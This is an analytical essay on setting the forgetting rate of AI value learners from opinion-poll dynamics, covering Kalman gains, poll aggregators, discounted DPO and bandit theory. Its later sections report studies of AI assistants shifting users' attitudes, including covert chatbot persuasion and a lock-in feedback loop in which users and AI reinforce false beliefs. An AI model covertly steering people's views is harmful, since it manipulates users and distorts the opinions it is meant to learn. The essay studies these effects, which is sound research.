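If opinion follows a local level model, the model's two variances determine exactly how fast a learner should discount old answers. If opinion also has a transient component, the best rate depends on whether the learner should track that component.

### The exact case

When polls of equal size arrive every day, the Kalman gain K settles at the value where each poll removes as much uncertainty as a day's movement in opinion adds. Let A be the variance of the prediction, V the variance of survey error and W the step variance. An update multiplies A by 1 − K, and the next day's movement adds W, so A stays constant only if

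K·A = W.

Since K = A/(A + V), A equals K·V/(1 − K). Substituting this and dividing by V gives K² = q(1 − K), where q is the signal-to-noise ratio W/V. The positive solution is

K = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2.

With a constant gain, each new estimate is K times the latest poll plus 1 − K times the previous estimate. The previous estimate has the same form, so yesterday's poll has a weight of K(1 − K), the poll before it K(1 − K)², and so on. These are exponential weights with a forgetting factor of

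λ = 1 − K.

The economist Milton Friedman used exponential weights in the 1950s to forecast income because they seemed plausible. In 1960 John Muth showed that they are optimal when the series is a random walk plus noise. QuantEcon's online lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* repeats the analysis with a Kalman filter. In its example, the noise has five times the standard deviation of the random walk's steps, which gives a gain of 0.181 and a forgetting factor of 0.819. Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, showed that Muth's result was already in Wold's 1938 doctoral thesis.

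For daily steps of 0.2 points and a daily poll of 1,000 people, q is 0.016. The gain is then 0.12, λ is 0.88 and the forgetting half-life is 5.5 days. When q is small, K is close to √q and the forgetting half-life is about

0.69/√q,

or 0.69 times the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the steps'.

For a learner that uses a window of N polls, sampling error has a variance of V/N, and under a random walk lag error has a variance of about W·N/3. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

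N ≈ √(3/q).

In the example, the best window is 14 days. When q is small, the best window is about 2.5 times as long as the best forgetting half-life. The window is slightly less accurate than exponential weights, with a standard error of 0.59 points compared with 0.54, because it gives a two-week-old poll as much weight as today's.

The right rate also depends on how much data the learner receives:

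| Daily steps | Polls of 1,000 people | q per polling interval | Forgetting half-life | Best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | One a week | 0.112 | 15 days | 36 days |
| 0.2 points | One a day | 0.016 | 5.5 days | 14 days |
| 0.2 points | Ten a day | 0.0016 | 1.7 days | 4 days |
| 0.05 points | One a day | 0.001 | 22 days | 55 days |

Opinion changes in the same way in the first three rows, but a learner with ten polls a day can forget nearly nine times as fast as one with a single poll a week. A forgetting factor that suits a monthly survey therefore won't suit a system that collects thousands of ratings a day, even if both measure the same opinion.

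The forgetting rate doesn't have to be very precise. A half-life that is twice or half the best value raises the standard error by only about 12%, and one that is off by a factor of four raises it by about 46%. This tolerance helps because short series give poor estimates of the step variance. But it doesn't help a learner whose estimated step variance is zero, since its half-life is infinite and its error keeps growing.

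The best forgetting rate can also change over time. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, lets the signal-to-noise ratio vary, so the model discounts old data faster when the series becomes more volatile relative to its noise. The method, which Shephard applied to American inflation, runs 1,000 or more Kalman filters in parallel and gives more weight to those that fit recent data best. A similar model of opinion would need enough data to estimate changes in volatility, but many attitude series are too short to estimate even a constant volatility.

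### A transient component the learner should ignore

Suppose now that opinion is the sum of a trend and a transient component, and that the learner should follow only the trend. Its builders might want it to adopt lasting changes in values but not fads. The transient component is then noise, and it is harder to remove than survey error. Today's transient is strongly correlated with yesterday's, so averaging a few days of polls hardly reduces it.

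Shephard describes a model of this form, a random walk observed with autoregressive error. The correction to the forgetting rate below is a new, unpublished derivation that uses a standard formula for averages of correlated values.

Let s be the standard deviation of the transient component and φ its autoregressive coefficient. The average of n independent values would have a variance of s²/n. For an AR(1), the variance of a long average is larger by a factor of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). To a learner that averages over a period much longer than the transient lasts, the transient therefore looks like independent noise with a variance of

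s²(1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

Adding the survey error gives the total noise variance. The gain is then approximately

K ≈ (standard deviation of trend steps)/√(V + s²(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)).

In this example, the trend steps are 0.05 points a day, which add up to about one point in a typical year, and 1,000 people are polled daily. If the learner's builders ignore the transient component, the forgetting half-life is 22 days. If there is a transient component with a standard deviation of 2 points and a shock half-life of 30 days, φ is 0.977 and the factor is 87, so 87 days of polls average out the transient only as well as one independent reading would. In effect, the transient adds a variance of about 346 to each day's poll, compared with 2.5 from sampling. Accounting for it lowers the gain to 0.0027 and raises the forgetting half-life to about 260 days.

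If the shock half-life is 60 days instead of 30, the forgetting half-life rises to about 365 days. A shock half-life is therefore not a forgetting half-life, and doubling one doesn't double the other. When the transient accounts for most of the noise, the relationship is approximately

forgetting half-life ≈ 1.18 × s × √(shock half-life)/(standard deviation of trend steps),

with both half-lives in days and the steps measured daily. The persistence estimate enters only through its square root, while the sizes of the transient and the trend steps enter in full. Halving the trend steps would double the forgetting half-life, which is a larger change than doubling the shock half-life causes.

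The formula somewhat overstates the best half-life for exponential weights, because it assumes that the learner's memory is much longer than the transient. Searching directly for the exponential weights with the smallest error gives about 230 days instead of 260 in the first case, and 305 instead of 365 in the second. The difference hardly affects accuracy. In the 30-day case, the typical error in estimating the trend is 0.94 points with either half-life, compared with 1.55 points for the learner that ignores the transient and forgets with a half-life of 22 days.

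A full Kalman filter with separate gains for the two components reduces the error only slightly further, to 0.92 points. It gives about a tenth of its weight to polls from the last few days, and the rest fades with a half-life of about 260 days. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a long memory, which a single forgetting factor can provide.

Collecting more data doesn't shorten this memory much. Ten polls a day instead of one would reduce the variance of survey error from 2.5 to 0.25, but the transient would still contribute 346, so the forgetting half-life would stay at about 260 days. Everyone interviewed in a given month is subject to the same passing mood, so it can be averaged out only over time.

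### When the target is current opinion

The calculation changes completely if the learner should estimate what people think now, including views they will soon abandon. The transient component is then part of what the learner has to measure, and only survey error is noise. This table compares the two targets for trend steps of 0.05 points and a daily poll of 1,000:

| Transient component | Half-life for the trend, from the formula | Half-life for the trend, from a direct search | Half-life for current opinion |
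|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 days | 22 days | 22 days |
| SD of 1 point, 30-day shock half-life | 130 days | 100 days | 6 days |
| SD of 2 points, 30-day shock half-life | 260 days | 230 days | 3 days |
| SD of 2 points, 60-day shock half-life | 365 days | 305 days | 4 days |

When the transient is larger, a learner following the trend should forget more slowly, and one following current opinion should forget faster. In the third row, the two forgetting half-lives differ by a factor of nearly 80, although the polls and the estimated model are the same. This difference comes from what the builders want the learner to follow, so better polling can't resolve it.

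A longer shock half-life leads to slower forgetting for both targets. For the trend, a more persistent transient takes longer to average out. For current opinion, forgetting is slower because a transient that lasts longer with the same standard deviation moves less each day.

### How long to wait before accepting a change

A slow forgetting factor filters out fads but also delays the learner's response to lasting changes. With a half-life of 260 days, a learner would take about 260 days to absorb half of a sudden, permanent six-point shift. The learner could instead detect the jump, treat it as provisional and decide later whether to accept it.

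The shock half-life directly determines how long the learner should wait. If h is the half-life and r is the fraction of a passing shock that the builders are prepared to tolerate, the waiting time is

h × log₂(1/r).

A passing shock with a 30-day half-life takes about 100 days to shrink to a tolerance of 10% of its original size. By then, a passing six-point shock would be down to 0.6 points, while a lasting one would still be six. A single poll of 1,000 people could usually distinguish them, since the 5.4-point difference is 3.4 times the poll's standard error. For a two-point shock, the difference would be 1.8 points, and the learner would need to average about seven such polls to make it three standard errors.

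Waiting adds error if the change turns out to be permanent. Suppose the harm from an error is proportional to its size and duration, and the aim is to follow the lasting level. A learner that ignores a permanent six-point jump for 100 days accumulates 600 point-days of error. One that immediately follows a temporary six-point jump up and then back down accumulates about 234 over the same period. Waiting is therefore better only if fewer than about 28% of jumps are permanent. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the jump or on the half-life, but it does depend on the 10% tolerance and on treating the two kinds of error as equally harmful.

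The waiting time from this rule is also as uncertain as the half-life. If the half-life is really 60 days, 31% of a passing shock remains after the 100-day wait. McCulloch's confidence interval for the half-life of shocks to an economic series runs from five periods to infinity, which would imply waiting anywhere from 17 periods to forever.

The rule is almost useless for series with long memory. In a monthly fractional series with d = 0.7, half of a shock disappears in about four months, but the shock takes about 900 months, or 75 years, to shrink to 10% of its original size. The builders would have to choose how long a change must persist to count as lasting, because the model has no clear boundary between lasting and passing changes.

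### Rates that poll aggregators use

Poll aggregators face the same choice, and most aim to estimate current opinion. Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's polling site, chooses the recency weights that best predict new polls over the following two weeks. It discounts old polls more aggressively for presidential approval than for voting intentions in congressional elections, because it finds that shifts in approval are more likely to be real. A learner could choose its forgetting factor the same way, without estimating a half-life. But a two-week test favors settings that follow any shock lasting two weeks, so it can't identify the right rate for following the trend.

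FiftyPlusOne (50+1) reduces a poll's weight by about 3% a day early in the 2026 election cycle, a half-life of 23 days, and by 14% a day in the final two weeks, a half-life of 4.6 days. It also drops polls older than 90 days, although at 3% a day a 90-day-old poll would have only about 6% of its original weight.

In a local level model with one poll of 1,000 people a day, the early rate would be right for daily steps of about 0.05 points and the late rate for steps of about 0.24 points. Polls also become more frequent as an election approaches, so opinion needn't become that much more volatile to justify the faster rate. If volatility stayed constant, however, the number of polls would have to rise about 25-fold.

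This comparison is rough because FiftyPlusOne adjusts each old poll before averaging, to account for the change since then in national voting intentions for Congress. If the Democrats have gained two points nationally since a poll three weeks ago, it adds two points to the Democratic candidate's share in that poll. This removes some of the lag error and allows a longer memory. The site also discounts old data much more slowly when estimating each polling firm's lean, with results from each election cycle counting half as much as those from the next. It can do this because a firm's methods usually change more slowly than a candidate's popularity.

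Another approach is to average estimates that use different forgetting rates. For Donald Trump's approval, the website 538 fitted a random-walk model three times, to polls from the last 30, 90 and 365 days, and averaged the three current estimates. Morris (2025), in *How our Trump approval polling average works*, explains that the volatility of opinion may change, and that averaging the three estimates responds to sudden shifts while removing noise in quiet periods. Each version estimates how much opinion typically moves in its own period and uses that to set how quickly it discounts older polls, so none is a simple average of the polls in its period. This method protects against relying on a single wrong volatility estimate, but all three versions still treat every shock as permanent.

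### How preference learners set the rate

Researchers who train language models on timestamped preferences usually set the forgetting rate without calculating it from an estimated model. The best-known example modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other. For each pair, DPO measures how much the new model has raised the probability of each response relative to a reference model, and training increases the difference between the preferred response's gain and the rejected one's.

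Son and colleagues call their modified method non-stationary DPO. It multiplies each pair's contribution to the training objective by

λ^(T − t − 1),

where t is the time when the person made the comparison and T is the present. As λ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. In their analysis the error has a learning part, from having limited data, and a tracking part, from changes in preferences. These correspond to sampling error and lag error in a poll average.

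The tests used artificial changes in preferences over 100 time steps. In one, answers to questions about global issues moved gradually from those typical of Americans to those typical of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. With λ = 0.95, a half-life of 13.5 steps, the discounted method predicted the latest preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. The advantage reached 20 percentage points when preferences changed suddenly and recently. Adding the date to each prompt so that the model could learn the change itself made little difference.

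For one set of tests with a sudden change at a known step c, they used

λ = 1 − ln(100)/(100 − c).

A change at step 51 gives λ = 0.906, a half-life of seven steps, and a change at step 81 gives 0.758, a half-life of 2.5 steps. In both cases, pairs from the time of the change have less than 1% of the weight of the newest pairs. Choosing λ this way works well in an experiment, but builders who knew the date of a complete change could discard everything before it.

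In a simpler simulation, final accuracy was about the same for any λ between 0.5 and 0.9, which again suggests that the exact rate matters little. The discounted method also did as well as ordinary DPO when preferences didn't change. However, the simulated changes all lasted until the test, so the newest preferences were always the right ones. A fad in the last 10 of the 100 steps would have received about 40% of the total weight with λ = 0.95, compared with 10% in ordinary DPO. The experiments therefore show the harm from forgetting too slowly but not from learning a fad.

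Other methods vary the rate or the form of the weights. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) estimates rankings that change over time by smoothing comparisons across neighbouring periods, and a bandwidth controls how far the smoothing extends. The method can use later comparisons as well as earlier ones, so it is better suited to reconstructing past preferences than to estimating what people want today.

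*Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) applies time decay within a single conversation, where a user might first say that they love spicy food and later mention a stomach ache. The method estimates how similar the latest message is to earlier ones and discounts those faster when the similarity is high, on the reasoning that people who correct themselves tend to reuse the same words. Liao acknowledges that similarity is an imperfect measure of conflict. Messages are also very similar when a user repeats a preference, and the earlier message is then still correct. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, does not decay.

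The exemption addresses a problem with a uniform forgetting factor, which would discount safety constraints as fast as preferences. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, separates the question of how to weight new preferences against old ones from the question of whether safety constraints should take priority over new preferences. Another common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, limits drift but doesn't correct an outdated measure of what people want, as *Controllable AI* (2026) notes.

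The selective method of Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy has no fixed forgetting rate. It keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user, and when a new error exceeds that average, it increases the uncertainty assigned to the features involved in that prediction. The average has its own forgetting factor, set at 0.3, but values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave nearly identical results. The method reacts within one interaction, which is useful after a real change. But it acted in about 40% of interactions, so many of the errors it responded to were presumably noise. Waiting for several errors in the same direction would reduce false alarms but delay the response.

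### Variation budgets

The theory behind many of these methods comes from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward from the one it chose. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses compared with choosing the best option at each moment.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, used a variation budget to limit how much the rewards could change. The budget is an upper limit on the sum, over all periods, of each period's largest absolute change in any option's average reward. It allows a steady drift, a few sudden jumps, or a burst of change followed by stability, and the theory's performance guarantee holds for all of them.

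With K options, T periods and a budget B, the smallest regret that any method can guarantee is of the order

(K·B)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

When rewards never change, regret grows more slowly, on the order of √T. Besbes and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the trade-off between random error and outdated observations.

A variation budget measures the total size of all changes, regardless of how long they persist. A six-point rise in support for a policy uses six points of the budget if it lasts and 12 if it later reverses, although the net change is then zero. A random walk whose daily steps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 points uses about 16 points in 100 days, while its typical net change is only two.

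Son and colleagues use such a budget in their theoretical formula for the forgetting factor,

λ = 1 − √(B/(D·T)),

where D is the number of features that describe the preferences. They assume that the builders know B. In their simulation with eight features and 100 time steps, the preferences followed a curved path of length 3.14, which gives λ = 0.937 and a half-life of about 11 steps. Had the preferences jumped directly to their new values, B would have been 2.83 and the half-life slightly longer. If they had then jumped back, B would have doubled and the half-life would have fallen from 11.3 steps to 7.9. A fad therefore makes the learner forget faster, which is the opposite of what a learner following the trend should do. It is reasonable for a bandit, which loses reward whenever it fails to give people what they want at the time.

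The same pattern appears in formulas for the window length. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2018), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, limit regret by the sum of two terms, w·B for outdated observations and D·T/√w for random error, where w is the window length. Balancing them gives, apart from a constant,

w = (D·T/B)^(2/3).

Doubling the budget shortens the window by 37% and shortens the memory in the formula for λ by about 29%. Theoretical results differ on the exponent. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) lists a weaker guarantee, of order B^(1/4) × T^(3/4), for windows, restarts and weighting in this type of problem. These formulas are designed for the worst pattern of change that the budget allows, so the forgetting speed they give may be wrong for a typical pattern.

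Cheung and colleagues mention an alternative close to the calculation for polls. If changes follow a stable random process, a learner could first estimate that process and then use it to set the window. They warn that this fails when changes can take any form, and propose a method that tries different windows in successive blocks of time and learns which earn the most reward. This method doesn't require knowing the budget, but its guarantee is weaker. It would also choose windows that suit current preferences, because it measures success only by current reward.

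Bandit theory has similar results for learners whose only feedback is which of two options a person prefers, the kind of data DPO uses. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2021) measures change by the number of switches and by total variation, and proves that its methods achieve nearly the best possible regret under each measure.

Counting switches has the same defect as a variation budget, since a fad that makes a different option best and then ends counts as two switches. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, count only changes that last long enough to matter. An option remains safe until its accumulated regret over some interval reaches √(K·n), where K is the number of options and n is the length of the interval. A significant shift occurs only when no option is safe. If there are two options and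 a new favourite is better by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the old favourite stops being safe after about 200 rounds. If preferences return to the old favourite before then, the change doesn't count. With a gap half as large, the change could last four times as long without counting.

Their algorithm achieves nearly the best possible regret without knowing how many significant shifts there will be. It occasionally retries rejected options to check whether they have improved. This gives a principled way to ignore brief fads, but the limit is measured in rounds of feedback rather than days. A system that receives one judgment a day would ignore a reversal lasting six months, while one that receives 1,000 a day would reach the 200-round limit in about five hours and could treat an afternoon's change of mood as significant.

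## Whether the calculation is valid for a value learner

The case for setting a learner's forgetting rate from survey estimates rests on seven premises:

1. Surveys measure what the learner should track.
2. The fitted model separates lasting changes from passing ones.
3. Future shocks will resemble past ones.
4. One fixed forgetting rate is adequate.
5. The learner's data behave like polls.
6. The learner doesn't move the opinion it measures.
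7. The learner should adopt lasting changes.

No published study seems to have tested the whole argument by using persistence estimates from surveys in a value learner. Son and colleagues come closest, since they trained on real survey answers, but they simulated the drift and chose λ by hand. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a version of the Kalman filter to learn from people's choices. Its counterpart to the step variance is 0.0001, which keeps training stable but is unrelated to how fast opinion moves. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) uses repeated survey waves, but to forecast how groups' values will change. The evidence for each premise is therefore indirect.

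### Survey answers and values

Answers to fixed survey questions are an imperfect guide to values. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), a paper on adjusting language models to match survey responses, lists question wording and respondents' wish to give a respectable answer among the possible distortions. It suggests recalibrating models when new survey waves appear.

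National averages can also hide groups that move in opposite directions, as White Democrats and White Republicans did on some questions after George Floyd's murder. If the movements cancel exactly, the learner will never forget its old data, even though they are now wrong about both groups.

Pooling people's choices can even reverse a ranking. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that a model trained on pooled choices may not rank options by their average value to people. Suppose 60% of people prefer option A with a strength of 2, and 40% prefer option B with a strength of 4. Option B has the higher average value. But the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of paired choices, measures strength in log-odds. On that scale, people would choose A about 54% of the time, so a model trained on their pooled choices would rank A higher.

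A defender can reply that the learner needs only its forgetting rate from the surveys and can learn the values themselves from its users. Constant biases in a question then do little harm, and analysts can estimate a separate rate for each group. This defence is reasonable for a system that serves a population but much weaker for a personal assistant, because a population's opinion can change through generational replacement while each person's views stay the same. Individual differences are also large. In the data that Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy used, one user could score a response 85 and another could score it 40.

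### How the assumed split changes the rate

Different models often fit the same polls equally well but give different estimates of how much of the movement is permanent, and the recommended rate depends heavily on that estimate. Suppose yearly changes in latent opinion have a standard deviation of 3 points, passing shocks have a half-life of 30 days, and the learner receives a poll of 1,000 people every day. The table shows the best λ for following the trend under three assumptions about the trend's share of the variance of these yearly changes. The last three columns give the typical error, in points, when the true share is 10%, 50% or 90%.

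| Assumed trend share | Best daily λ | Forgetting half-life | Error if 10% is true | If 50% is true | If 90% is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.997 | 232 days | 0.94 | 1.52 | 1.94 |
| 50% | 0.988 | 58 days | 1.22 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 0.936 | 10 days | 1.76 | 1.35 | 0.76 |

The forgetting half-life varies by a factor of more than 20 across the three rows, and an analyst with a few years of polls may be unable to rule any of them out. But the middle row is a fairly safe choice, because its error is at most 38% above the best achievable in these cases, while the wrong extreme can more than double the error. A learner can therefore cope with an uncertain split, although its builders would then have chosen the rate as a hedge and used the surveys only to find the range of possibilities.

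### Whether future shocks resemble past ones

Lasting shifts in moral opinion are rare, so even a long series gives only an imprecise estimate of how often to expect them. If a 50-year series contains three such shifts, and they occur at random at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the average gap between them runs from about 6 to 81 years. The rate may also change.

Changes in a country's values are hard to classify even in retrospect. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) followed 40 countries through three or four waves of the World Values Survey between about 1999 and 2023. It placed each country on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from concern with security to self-expression. Ten countries moved in a consistent direction, four hardly moved, and seven seemed to reverse. The other 19 could not be classified because sampling error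 alone left the shape of their paths uncertain.

Extrapolation from the past fails worst when values reverse direction. Daryani and colleagues cite several Soviet successor states that moved back towards traditional and security-focused values after the economic collapse of the early 1990s. An analyst who had estimated volatility from the calmer decades before would have set the learner's rate too low. The four recent language models in the study also rarely reproduced reversals, although they usually placed countries near their latest surveyed positions, with a lag of several years.

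Analysts can get more examples by pooling many issues or countries, but they must then assume that opinion on marriage, say, follows the same rules as opinion on taxes. They can also let the model re-estimate volatility as new data arrive. The learner then spends less time using an outdated rate, but it still cannot adjust until part of the change has appeared in the data. Better statistics help with this premise the least of the seven, because no analysis of past surveys can supply the missing examples.

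### One forgetting rate or several

A learner with a single forgetting rate responds to every surprise in the same way. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove a related result about exploration, which means trying options that don't currently look best. In their setting, no fixed exploration rate works well both when preferences are stable and when they change.

One alternative to a fixed forgetting rate is to run several rates at once and combine their estimates. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, show that a few simple learners, each correcting a fixed fraction of its error, can together approximate a full changepoint model. A correction by Wilson, Nassar and colleagues (2018) changed some of the results, so the idea is more reliable than the original numbers. *Deviation from the matching law reflects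 an optimal strategy* also keeps each learner's speed fixed, and it adjusts how much weight each one gets.

A two-component Kalman filter instead has one gain for the trend and another for the transient component. A third method resets the learner when it detects a break. The review *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a simplified version that considers only whether a break has just occurred. When a break seems likely, the learning rate rises sharply, which in effect restarts learning.

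The table shows how far each of these methods has raised its estimate of the trend after a six-point shock that either lasts or fades with a half-life of 30 days. The figures exclude survey error. The ideal result is 6 if the shock lasts and 0 if it fades.

| Method | Lasting shift, after 30 days | After 180 days | Passing shock, after 30 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate, half-life of 230 days | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
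| Average of three rates (10, 58 and 230 days) | 2.5 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Two-component filter | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reset, then average all later polls | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

The filter in this example is set up for small trend steps and passing shocks with a standard deviation of 2 points. It does little better than the single rate at recognising a large lasting shift. But it estimates current opinion as well as the trend, so a learner could use the estimate of current opinion for everyday requests and the trend for decisions with long-term effects. The reset is best if the shift lasts and worst if it fades. The average of three rates is a compromise, which the learner could improve by giving more weight to whichever rate has best predicted opinion several months ahead.

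Tomašev and colleagues simulate an assistant that learns faster after a shock. This rule works well in their simulation, but it depends on the distance between the user's values and the values that would best suit the current environment, which a real assistant can't observe. They also warn that rapid adjustments may cause oscillations.

A fixed rate is therefore adequate when opinion drifts slowly and the builders can accept delays of many months after a sudden shift. If they can't, they need an adaptive method, and survey estimates can still help set its parameters.

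### Polls and user feedback

A poll arrives on a known date from a sample that is meant to represent the population. A value learner's feedback can arrive at any time, from whoever happens to use the system. The first difficulty is converting a forgetting rate from one to the other. If λ is the factor per day and the learner receives n observations a day, the equivalent factor per observation is

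λ^(1/n).

With n observations a day, the half-life in observations is n times the half-life in days. A half-life of 60 days means λ = 0.9885 per day, or 0.999988 per rating for a learner that receives 1,000 ratings a day. Applying 0.95 to each rating by mistake would give that learner a half-life of about 20 minutes. For a user who gives one rating a week, the same factor would give a half-life of about three months.

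In one test, Son and colleagues spread 10,000 comparisons evenly over 100 time steps and applied λ = 0.95 per step, so the half-life of 13.5 steps covered about 1,350 comparisons. Discounting by time is usually safer when activity varies. If a scandal causes a burst of ratings, a learner that discounts per observation will forget its older data in days. Even after converting the rate between time steps and observations, builders should recalculate it from the learner's own amount of data and noise.

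That noise is harder to estimate than sampling error. Keswani and colleagues found that people's answers were less stable for choices they found difficult, so the error varies between questions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's judgments may also shift with workload, time on task and the content seen earlier. Ratings from one session would then share some error. If the errors in 60 ratings have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the average of those ratings is about as precise as the average of nine independent ones. A learner that counts them as 60 independent ratings will underestimate the noise and forget too fast.

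A change in who gives feedback can look like an opinion shock. Suppose 70% of younger users and 50% of older users support a policy. If the share of younger users rises from 30% to 50%, average support rises from 56% to 60% even though nobody has changed their mind. The choice of raters can also affect which period's opinions a model represents. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) suggests that contemporary raters may be one reason why language models match recent opinion better than older opinion. Builders can reduce these problems with pollsters' methods, such as weighting the feedback to a fixed mix of users and repeating some questions to estimate the noise. But a learner usually gets feedback only on the responses it showed, and weighting can't recover opinions about the others.

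### When the learner changes what it measures

A poll of 1,000 people has almost no effect on national opinion, but an assistant that talks to millions of people every day might affect it a lot. That influence could create some of the persistence that the assistant's builders measure.

In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant that learns a user's values can slow the fading of a change in them. At each step under the default settings, the user's values move 5% of the way toward what suits the environment and 10% of the way toward the assistant's picture of the user. That picture moves 10% of the way toward the user's values. I calculated the following half-lives from these rates, leaving out social influence and random change. Without the assistant, a passing change in values has a half-life of 13.5 steps. If the change lasts long enough for the assistant to learn it, its later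 fading has a half-life of about 25 steps. If builders took this slower fading as a reason to halve the assistant's learning rate, the half-life would rise to about 34 steps.

Feedback can also make a shock fade faster at first and then more slowly. If the user's values jump while the assistant still has its old estimate of them, half of the jump disappears in about five steps, but 10% remains after 60 steps, compared with 5% without the assistant. An analyst could mistake this pattern for long memory.

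Society as a whole may slow down too. In an extension of the model, institutions adapt to the population's average values, and the population adapts to the institutions. If institutions close 5% of the gap between them and those values at each step, the assistant reduces the long-run speed of social change by a third. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. The strength of the assistant's influence is an assumption in all these calculations.

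*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a different kind of feedback, in which people count their own opinions twice. Users express beliefs, an AI system learns and repeats them, and users take the repetition as independent evidence. In the paper's model, a trust level of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The model's group becomes confident in a false belief if the number of users, multiplied by the AI's trust in each user and each user's trust in the AI, exceeds 1. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 in both directions are enough.

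Qiu and colleagues also analysed a year of ChatGPT conversations from about 167,000 users. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When they followed heavy users individually, all six estimates of the updates' effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant. Something else may have changed on the same dates, so this is only early evidence of a feedback loop.

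Experiments show more clearly that AI systems can influence people, at least in the short term. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some with an assistant that offered biased suggestions. The attitudes that the assistant's users expressed afterwards moved towards its position. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad. They changed about 33% of their answers when a biased AI system disagreed, and 0.3% when it agreed.

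Influence in ordinary use may be much smaller. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot, which for some of them argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these voters' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. About 40% of the people assigned to the covert arguments never had a conversation that mentioned the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics.

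This is good evidence against large, rapid effects from covert persuasion on a single issue. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that reflects users' own past values back to them, since this reflection could happen in any conversation and continue for years. Some effects also last for weeks. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later.

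Builders can avoid the feedback by estimating persistence from surveys taken before people used AI assistants, but those estimates will become inaccurate if assistants change how shocks fade. A better check is to give a random group of users an assistant that doesn't remember their values, and compare how long opinion changes last in that group and among other users. Qiu and colleagues note that AI companies are well placed to run such randomised studies. The studies would still miss influence that spreads between the groups through conversation or the news.

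### Lasting changes and correct ones

A change in opinion can last because people have thought carefully, or because propaganda, habit or fear keeps it in place. Qiu and colleagues give slavery and racism as examples of harmful beliefs that a population may converge on. A learner that had followed lasting opinion in a slave-owning society would have learned to support slavery. Tomašev and colleagues, whose model rewards people for fitting their environment, acknowledge that resisting social processes can be morally necessary.

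A short-lived change can also be right. Support for Black Lives Matter fell quickly after its peak in June 2020, but the fall doesn't show that the people who withdrew their support had been mistaken in June. They may have reconsidered, or their attention may have moved elsewhere. Either way, a learner with a long memory would have given the June figure little weight.

The best reply is that a view's persistence is evidence of what people settle on after their first reaction, even if it isn't evidence that the view is true or just. A system that serves people has reason to care about what they settle on. On this account, the forgetting rate protects the learner from fads, and other safeguards, such as rights that no majority can remove, have to protect people from lasting injustice.

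Persistence is incomplete evidence even of what people settle on. In the kidney study, 196 of the 404 participants gave fairly stable answers and relied on fewer patient characteristics in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. The change could last equally long either way, and we can't tell which happened from their choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

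Another option is to ask people later whether they stand by how their preferences changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) calls this reflective endorsement, the degree to which a person's later preferences support the path that led to them. It could separate a regretted fad from a brief change of mind that someone still defends years later. But the result depends on when people are asked, and a person whose assistant has shaped their preferences may endorse them because of that influence. Reflective endorsement is therefore a sound test only if the assistant's influence is small or its builders can measure it.
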